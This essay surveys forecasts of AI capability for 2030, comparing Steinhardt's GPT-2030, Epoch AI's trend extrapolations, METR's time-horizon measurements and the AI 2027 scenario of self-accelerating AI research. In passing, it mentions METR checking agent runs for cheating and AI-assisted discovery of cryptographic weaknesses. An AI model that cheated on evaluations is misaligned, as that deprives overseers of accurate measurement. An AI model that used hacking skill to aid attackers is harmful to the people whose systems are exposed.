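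At 125 times human speed, eight hours of thinking takes less than four minutes. Running fewer, faster copies makes sense when each step of a job depends on the one before, as in a single long proof. Ordinary copies get more done when the job divides easily, such as checking thousands of separate files.

Two of the essay's more striking claims need correcting. One is that 360,000 fast copies could each do a year's work in three days. The formula gives only 14,400 fast copies in place of 1.8 million ordinary ones. The researcher Tom Davidson caught this error and Steinhardt accepted the correction, but the old number still appears in copies of the essay.

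The other claim is that GPT-2030 could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months because each copy runs at 5 times human speed. The speed of each copy is not enough to establish this, because the total rate of work depends on how many chips the developer has. Elsewhere in the essay, Steinhardt assumes that a training run lasts up to 1.2 years, which implies enough hardware for at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. If the run did take 1.2 years, the same hardware would need another 1.2 years to do the work. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips.

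### Learning shared between copies

People pass on skills slowly, by talking, writing and demonstrating, but copies of a language model have identical parameters, so a change that improves one copy will improve all of them. Steinhardt credited this argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Millions of people could use the model at once, and each conversation would produce small adjustments to its parameters. A central server would average the adjustments and apply the average to every copy.

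With a million copies learning at human speed, the model would gain a million days of experience every day, or 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. He based the million copies partly on the training hardware, which could run 1.5 million, as above. He also estimated from usage in January 2023 that ChatGPT was writing about 50,000 person-days of text a day for 13 million daily users, so a service with about 20 times as many users would reach a million.

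One reader of the essay objected that a model would learn less from each of these years than a person would. A person who studies for a year looks for gaps in what they know and tries to connect the parts. A model that learns from its users gets only what they send, which is mostly tasks they expect it to do well. Ten million requests for a polite email would probably teach it little more than ten thousand would. Steinhardt did allow for a related limit, a "critical batch size" beyond which averaging more examples at once brings little benefit, but that limit doesn't account for which examples the model gets.

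### What would still need people

Steinhardt named three obstacles to using this workforce. First, GPT-2030's skills would be uneven, so it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. Second, it would have to wait for the results of experiments, since running a million copies would not make a cell culture grow faster. Third, it could not work alone for long. The models of 2023 wrote a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. His very rough guess was that the 2030 system could do several human-equivalent days of work before someone had to reset or redirect it. Because it would work at 5 times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours.

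He therefore expected the largest effects on work that suits the model's skills, needs only data that is quick to collect, and can be either split into small, reliable steps or checked automatically. Mathematics meets all these conditions, and he predicted that GPT-2030 would outcompete most professional mathematicians. The United States has only about 3,000 of them, so the system could produce ten times the profession's yearly output every few days. In machine learning, he predicted that GPT-2030 would run experiments and write up results while researchers chose the questions and judged the answers. A graduate student would then have the resources of a professor with several strong students.

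Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster of AI, disputed the limit on working alone. In a reply to the essay he predicted that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years, because the skills would transfer to longer jobs. (He also argued that earlier models would already speed up AI research, so the abilities forecast for 2030 would come sooner.)

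This disagreement depends on whether models can notice and repair their own mistakes. If they can, a long job is not much harder than a short one, and Kokotajlo's prediction is plausible. Otherwise, the arithmetic of the 20-step task applies, and there is no reason for the length of job a model can finish to jump suddenly from days to months.

Another reader suggested a different reason for regular check-ins. An employee could work alone for weeks, but after a few days their understanding of what the manager wants would be out of date. More capable models would still have this problem, because the manager has the information they lack.

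A researcher who posts as Xuan doubted the predictions of superhuman skill. She cited experiments in which transformers solved multi-step problems using shortcuts that failed on unfamiliar cases. A large enough collection of shortcuts can match the correct method on any finite set of examples, so she did not see how more data or computation would force a model to learn the method itself. Others replied that transformers can do much more when they write out intermediate steps or work with other software, and that the models of 2030 might not be transformers at all. Reasoning models have since made writing out steps standard practice, and their results in mathematics are the best test of her objection so far.

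### Mathematics since the forecast

The Metaculus forecasters whom Steinhardt cited gave 2028 as the median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques and no model built for the competition. Its researchers told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning and then increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours per problem. Nobody could have predicted that method from the trends of early 2023. A first-order forecast assumes that new methods will keep appearing at about the same rate as before, but in mathematics they appeared faster.

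In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tested AI systems on research-level work by releasing First Proof, ten unpublished problems from their own research, and giving the systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, after the company withdrew its claim to have solved a sixth. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without experts. First Proof resembles the test Steinhardt proposed, but a full version would also need professors to attempt the same problems outside their own specialities.

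By the summer OpenAI was reporting solutions to unsolved problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each result had cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's own prices, and that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

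The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. The question is a Millennium Prize Problem, with a prize of $1 million. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. An OpenAI model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it in a form that a computer could check, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the date the model's training began, eleven days before the announcement.

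On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to the company, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model therefore produced work OpenAI thought worth publishing on roughly one problem in eleven, which answers the question Willison had raised about the earlier batch.

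Many of these results remain unverified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after finding that a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. Experts could need months or years to confirm the most famous claims in the collection, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

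Steinhardt chose mathematics as his clearest case because people know when someone has proved a theorem, but this has turned out to be only partly true. OpenAI supplied versions of many results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof. A person still has to check that the code proves the intended statement. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

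A second Millennium problem shows how such checking works. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists, convened by the company, accepted the claim after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language, and the committee did not claim to fully understand it. The proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also reports that the physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, believes ten people like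 Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Witten expects the second part, for which nobody has laid such groundwork, to be a long way off.

Witten's remark fits Steinhardt's picture well. Some problems stay open because too few people have the skill and patience to work on them, and copies of a capable model remove that shortage. The second part may need an idea that nobody has had, and there is less reason to think more copies would help with that.

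OpenAI's model has probably reached the level that Steinhardt predicted for proving well-posed theorems, about four years early. His larger claim, that GPT-2030 could automate almost all mathematical research, goes well beyond the evidence, since people chose the 4,000 problems and are still trying to understand the answers. Xuan's doubts about superhuman skill look wrong for mathematics, but her explanation could still be right, because a correct proof does not show whether the model used a general method or a huge number of shortcuts.

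### The other predictions in late 2026

Hacking resembles mathematics in that an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography. Willison gives the cost as $100,000 in tokens and quotes prompts with instructions to ignore easy targets. This is specialist work, but a few discoveries at that price do not show that a model is better than the best human hackers across the field.

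Steinhardt feared that such skill would help attackers. Several readers replied that defenders could run the same model on their own software first and fix the flaws it found. That works for companies that update their products promptly, but it does little for the many routers and other devices whose software nobody updates.

The evidence on coding is mixed. Anthropic says AI writes most of its code, but engineers supervise it. In machine learning, the division of labour that Steinhardt predicted for 2030 has already begun to appear. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) describes how agents set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days.

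Writing speed reached the forecast level almost at once. A preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release, six times the human rate, and later slowed to about 1,200. Writing speed has since become a much less useful measure, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line answer, and users can't judge from its speed how long a job will take. The 88 hours for Navier–Stokes are more informative, given that mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades.

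Copies of a model do not yet learn from their users in the way that Hinton and Steinhardt described. Anything a developer learns from users' conversations reaches the model only through another round of training. Copies do learn in parallel before release, through reinforcement learning. Many copies attempt checkable problems at once, and the successful attempts change the parameters they all share. Parallel learning therefore works, but developers choose the problems, and the learning mostly stops when the model goes on sale. Whether models will learn on the job by 2030 is a separate dispute.

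| Prediction for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Probably reached by an unreleased model; many proofs await checking |
| Superhuman at coding and hacking | Specialist-level results, but no clear lead over the best people |
| Writes at 5 times the human rate of thought | Reached in 2023 by one version of GPT-4, for a time |
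| 1.8 million human-years of work per training run | Unknown, because developers do not disclose training compute |
| 2,500 human-years of learning a day | Parallel learning in training, but not from users during use |
| New kinds of data bring unfamiliar abilities | Unclear; OpenAI credited its olympiad result to reinforcement learning and longer thinking |
| Works alone for several human-equivalent days | About two working days, at a 50% success rate |

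Copying and speed do not by themselves make GPT-2030 a different kind of worker, because GPT-4 had both. Steinhardt estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 could have produced 130,000 years of work. That capacity was of little use, because a thousand copies of a model that cannot finish a job are no more help than one. In mathematics, a single copy can now sometimes finish the job, so extra copies have become valuable, and OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and publish the results. Extra copies would become valuable in other fields too once a single copy became reliable enough there. Mathematics had the advantage that computers can check proofs, but OpenAI's olympiad researchers told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for general intelligence will be more loosely specified and harder to mark right or wrong.

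## The view that steady trends lead to a capable collaborator

Steinhardt extended recent rates of progress and then adjusted for reasons to expect a change. A simpler approach is to measure how fast the resources used for AI and its test scores have grown, then extend both trends to 2030 with almost no adjustment. The resulting forecast is an AI system that can take over large pieces of computer work while people set the goals and check the results. It would be far more useful than the agents of 2026 but could have the same design.

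The fullest version of this forecast is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025. Google DeepMind, which had a stake in the answer, commissioned it, but Epoch AI gives its data and assumptions in enough detail for others to check.

### The case for extending the trends

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the rate did not change when researchers invented the transformer. Epoch AI points out that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. Anyone who expects this growth to break from its trend before 2030 therefore needs a specific reason.

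Epoch AI also argues that compute is the main driver of capability, and that new algorithms matter largely because they let developers put more compute to use. It gives the example of reasoning models, whose training made it worthwhile to use more compute when answering questions. Once scores on a task have started to rise, more compute usually raises them further. But on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, differences in training compute account for only about 45% of the variation in scores.

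Capability can keep rising while training compute stalls, because developers can improve their methods or use more computation when the model answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet beat it on a range of benchmarks. This favors forecasting the capabilities of 2030 by extending the trend in capability directly, rather than deducing them from training compute alone.

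### What the trends imply for inputs

The table gives Epoch AI's growth rates and the levels they lead to. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many developers trained models on in 2023 and 2024.

| Input | Growth per year | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | About 10^29 FLOP |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 2 to 3 times | Billions of dollars per model |
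| Training data for language models | 2.7 times | Uncertain, because the mix of data will change |
| Capacity of installed AI chips | 2.3 times | Equivalent to 600 million H100s |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |

A training run of 10^29 FLOP would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. A cluster that could do it in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, but the developer would use it for many jobs, so each model would account for only a small part of that cost. Epoch AI thinks investors could justify the expense. AI companies' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year, and at that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

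The same chips would have to run the finished models. Epoch AI assumes three billion workers who spend a third of their time working and could do a quarter of their tasks remotely. Using one H100 for each remote task being done at any given time would take 250 million chips, less than half the projected stock. By this rough calculation, there would be enough chips to make a capable collaborator widely available.

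Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which appear to conflict. They match three and five years of fivefold annual growth (5³ = 125 and 5⁵ = 3,125). The larger figure compares 2030 with "today", which fits a starting point in 2025, but the smaller one has no stated starting point. If it starts in 2027, both figures imply the same growth rate. If it also starts in 2025, it implies that growth slows to about 2.6-fold a year.

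A technical supplement to the same report has a third figure, 10,000-fold, which starts from GPT-4. Converting all of them to FLOP makes them easier to compare:

| Projection | Starting point | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 1,000-fold | Largest models of 2025, about 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Bengio and colleagues: 3,000-fold | The same | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Bengio and colleagues: 125-fold | The same, if the figure starts in 2025 | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
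| Bengio and colleagues: 10,000-fold | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Three of the four projections are within a factor of three of each other, and the 125-fold figure, counted from 2025, is close to Steinhardt's estimate of 1.0 × 10^28. Outsiders still can't check these projections because developers keep their training compute secret.

### Extending benchmark scores

Epoch AI stresses compute, but its benchmark forecasts plot scores against dates instead. For each benchmark, Epoch AI kept only the models that were plausibly the best when their scores came out. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve with the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the date in place of a model's capability. If the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the curve gives 80% a year later and 94% the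 year after that, with the gains shrinking only because the score is nearing its maximum.

Extrapolation works only once scores have begun to rise. If every model still does no better than chance, there is no trend to extend. Epoch AI therefore declined to predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, and described its forecasts as a minimum.

In September 2025, the best models solved about 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source programs. If the trend continued, scores would near the maximum in 2026. Scores on RE-Bench, whose research-engineering problems take a person about eight hours, would do the same in 2027. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 agents would fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems without help. It was much less sure about open-ended projects, such as building a new database from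 a general description, because no benchmark covered them properly.

The report estimated that AI would make scientists at least 10–20% more productive at desk work, a modest gain. The figure comes from trials of a coding assistant that began in late 2023. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the report, acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Six of seven studies of programmers found gains of 20–70%, but the seventh, arguably the most rigorous, found that AI slowed them down by about 20%.

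In mathematics, Epoch AI forecast that models could solve FrontierMath, a benchmark with problems up to research level, as early as 2027. Mathematicians told the benchmark's creators that a system able to do this could check calculations, test conjectures and handle routine technical work. Epoch AI thought AI could plausibly prove substantial results by itself before 2030, but was unsure whether it would.

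AI has further to go in biology. Epoch AI expected models to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, and to predict within a few years how small molecules attach to proteins. Predicting whether any two proteins interact would probably take longer, because current methods give many false positives. Even large advances would have little effect on the medicines available in 2030, since trials and approval typically take eight years.

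Weather forecasting depends on specialised models, so it is little evidence about a general collaborator, but it shows what prediction can achieve when it takes little compute. AI systems already beat conventional methods by 10–30% on variables such as temperature and wind. The AI system GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, whereas the leading conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expected the next gains to come from better forecasts of rare events such as hurricanes and from new sources of data.

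AI has already exceeded the mathematics forecast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026. By then, OpenAI's model had also produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Epoch AI had given proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which AI showed little improvement, so its method had no trend to extrapolate.

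The SWE-bench forecast is harder to score. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one in six of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score close to 100% would reflect memorisation as much as skill.

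These results support Epoch AI's description of its forecasts as a minimum, at least for mathematics. The target dates for the RE-Bench and biology forecasts have not yet arrived. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in biology, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that the biology forecast will be met on time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Unlike a benchmark score, the time horizon has no ceiling in principle, which makes it the most popular measure for long extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

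1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For the rest it relies on estimates or the times from quality checks.
3. It connects a model to tools and runs it six times on each task, checking for runs in which the model cheated.
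4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not agents, which are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays to do the tasks start without any knowledge of the project, so their two hours are not equivalent to two hours of an experienced employee's work. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

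Bengio and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes for the best systems of 2025, compared with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours. If every step of a task carried the same independent risk of failure, as in the 20-step example, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 48 minutes. The actual gap is wider, partly because a model fails some tasks every time. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

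The 50% horizon has risen quickly:

| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table METR (2026) published in January with a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

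METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails and enough that it completes. Few of its tasks are long enough that the newest models fail them, so the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the curve beyond them. The value for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit.

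Later measurements haven't solved this problem. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different measure, the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. It estimates Astra's at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may have reached that level in September. This is another trend forecast that was too low, though Astra came close to exhausting that set of tasks too.

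### From 12 hours to December 2030

Extending the time horizon requires a doubling time, and METR's data support several. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2023, METR calculated 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the same history look steeper. For models since 2024 alone, the January figure was 89 days. Estimates from later in 2026 are around four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, gave 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

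From February 2026 to December 2030 is 58 months. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it doubles 8.3 times:

12 hours × 2^(58/7) ≈ 3,700 hours

That is nearly two working years of 2,000 hours each. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times, with a one-year doubling time added to represent a severe slowdown. A working month is counted as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in December 2030 | Passes one working month |
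|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Hypothetical slowdown | 2 months | December 2029 |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 years | May 2028 |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old tasks | 10 years | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | Nearly 70 years | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | Estimates from 2026 | 139 years | May 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | Over 5,000 years | January 2027 |

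Forecasters who agree completely about the models of early 2026 can therefore differ by a factor of more than 70 about 2030, because one assumes a doubling time of seven months and the other four. METR's change of tasks alone moves the 2030 forecast from ten years to nearly 70. A claim that AI will do "a year's work" or "a career's work" by 2030 depends mostly on the doubling time, so anyone who makes it should say which one they used and why.

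The largest numbers also have no clear meaning. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be divided into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Hardly any work that takes 139 years is a single task in this sense, and nobody could pay professionals to complete one for comparison.

The last column is much less sensitive. Every row passes one working month by the end of 2029, even the one in which doubling takes a year. This is the best argument for expecting a capable collaborator by 2030, because it would hold even if there were a large error in the trend. The OECD's scenario of continued rapid progress also describes month-long tasks.

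The conclusion applies to well-specified software tasks at 50% reliability. For 80% reliability, Bengio and colleagues start from tasks that take 30 minutes, assume that this length doubles every seven months, and project tasks lasting several days by 2030. If the 30-minute figure is for February 2026, the projection is about six and a half working days in January 2030 and nearly four working weeks in December 2030.

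METR found that horizons outside software grow at similar rates but start from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and they succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A collaborator that can handle a month of programming in 2030 might manage only a few hours of work in some other jobs.

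### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All these projections depend on developers finding more data, chips, power and money. Data may run short first. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10^13 tokens of high-quality public text, and the largest training sets are approaching that size. Epoch AI puts the total for all public text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, enough for training sets to keep growing until at least 2027.

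If human text runs short, developers can add images and video, or have models generate training text. DeepSeek reportedly turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems into trillions of tokens for R1's reasoning training. Generating text works well when a program can check the answers. In creative writing or strategic planning, errors can go unnoticed and build up as one model learns from another's output. A shortage of human text could therefore slow progress in less checkable work but not in programming, and a general collaborator would have to do both.

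Power looks more manageable. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training run of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figure of 10 gigawatts is within that range, but its growth rate gives that figure only if a 2025 run used about 250 megawatts. The same rate gives about 4 gigawatts from a 100-megawatt start. OpenAI and Meta have planned single sites of one to just over two gigawatts. Developers can spread a training run across several sites, and can add gas generators or solar panels with batteries faster than they can build large power stations. Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem can be solved after that.

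Chips are a tighter limit. A new factory takes three to five years to build, and a shortage of one component can delay the rest. For instance, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it.

Epoch AI's growth rates for training runs and chip capacity also cannot both continue for long. The largest training runs use about 2.5% of installed AI chip capacity. That capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, but training runs grow four- to fivefold, so each new run takes a larger share. After five years, the share would be about 40% with fourfold growth and over 100% with fivefold growth. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Fourfold growth can therefore just about last until 2030, but fivefold growth would have to slow earlier unless developers trained for longer or chip production sped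 up.

Spending trends point to a similar date. The cost of hardware for the largest clusters has been rising 1.9-fold a year. If that continues, it would grow from $200 billion in 2030 to about $5 trillion in 2035, roughly a sixth of the current US economy. Investors might pay that for AI that could do most work, but they are very unlikely to pay it for a slightly better assistant.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner, with "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Part of his argument is that reinforcement learning at first used only a small fraction of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without adding much to the total cost. Once it uses as much compute as the rest of training, each further increase is expensive. On this view, the rapid gains of 2024 to 2026 came partly from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning.

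Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that compute and the number of AI researchers can grow at recent rates until around 2030, but will then run into limits. Progress would then slow unless AI had become capable enough to justify much larger investments or to do the research itself. If he is right and AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, people should expect a longer wait, because the fastest growth in resources will be over.

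Growth in the inputs does appear to slow around 2030, but the size of the slowdown could vary widely. Suppose capability rises by the same amount each time training compute grows tenfold. If compute then grows only as fast as the stock of chips, at 2.3-fold a year instead of fivefold, its contribution to yearly progress falls by about half. If spending stops growing altogether, developers get only the improvement in chips per dollar, about 1.3-fold a year, and the contribution falls by about five-sixths. Better algorithms would add further progress. They have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, although researchers might find such savings more slowly with less compute for experiments.

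A slowdown starting in 2027 would matter a great deal for systems that do years of work unaided, but much less for the collaborator. Even if the time horizon's doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight in February 2026, the horizon would still pass one working month in the second half of 2028.

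## The view that automated AI research brings a break before 2030

Todd allowed that progress might not slow in the early 2030s if AI is doing the research itself by then. A company could add researchers by running more copies of a model, so progress could speed up even as chips and money became harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor. Forecasters who expect a break before 2030 think this process could begin with a narrower system, one that is good at AI research.

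### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this view its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, each one a tenfold gain. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and more efficient algorithms added about as much again. Developers made further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason before it answered. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He thought a second jump of that size was plausible by 2027 and would produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job.

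Aschenbrenner estimated that there would then be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers around the clock. He argued that this workforce could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. That would be another jump roughly as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, presents the argument as a month-by-month story about a fictional company. Over four stages, the company's models speed up the research that leads to the next model. The last column of the table gives *AI 2027*'s estimates of how fast AI research would go at each stage, compared with people working without AI.

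| Stage | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, including the choice of experiments | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best person | November 2027 | 250 times |
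| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level far above the best person | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

A year of progress at the human pace would take about two weeks at 25 times that pace and a day and a half at 250 times. No data exist on research at close to these speeds, so the later rows are far more speculative than the first.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead now use a slightly different first stage, the automated coder. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this stage from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data on time horizons. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which led him to cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need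 from three years of work to one.

That requirement is a weak point of the method. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They subtract one from the uplift to get the gain, then estimate how quickly the gain doubles. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast has a gain of 0.5.

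Their latest forecast is much earlier. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this stage as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Progress from there to superintelligence could be slower than in the scenario. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

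### The feedback condition

METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for this process, for any case in which AI helps to improve AI. Others use it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. It's already happening in the loosest sense but not in the strictest, so people who disagree about whether it has "begun" may just be using the term differently. Forecasts for 2030 depend mainly on how strong the feedback is.

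Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips do twice as much research, because they can run twice as many copies. Against that, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let r be the number of doublings in software efficiency that come from each doubling of cumulative research effort. One more doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

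2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress slows unless somebody adds more chips.

The initial jump in speed also matters. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, software efficiency doubles about every seven months. Suppose replacing people with AI immediately makes research ten times as fast, so the first doubling takes 22 days. The table shows how much progress the first year would bring.

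| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Progress in the first year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | 2 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Nearly 4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | No limit: the formula reaches infinity within 7 months |

The bottom row can't literally happen, because software efficiency has some physical limit. The row for 0.7 may be more useful. The feedback there is too weak to sustain itself, but one year would still bring four years of progress at the old pace. Someone comparing systems from before and after that year could reasonably call it a break. If r is 1.2 and there is no initial jump, though, the first year would bring only about 4% more doublings than the old pace. An r above 1 is therefore neither necessary for a break before 2030 nor enough to guarantee one.

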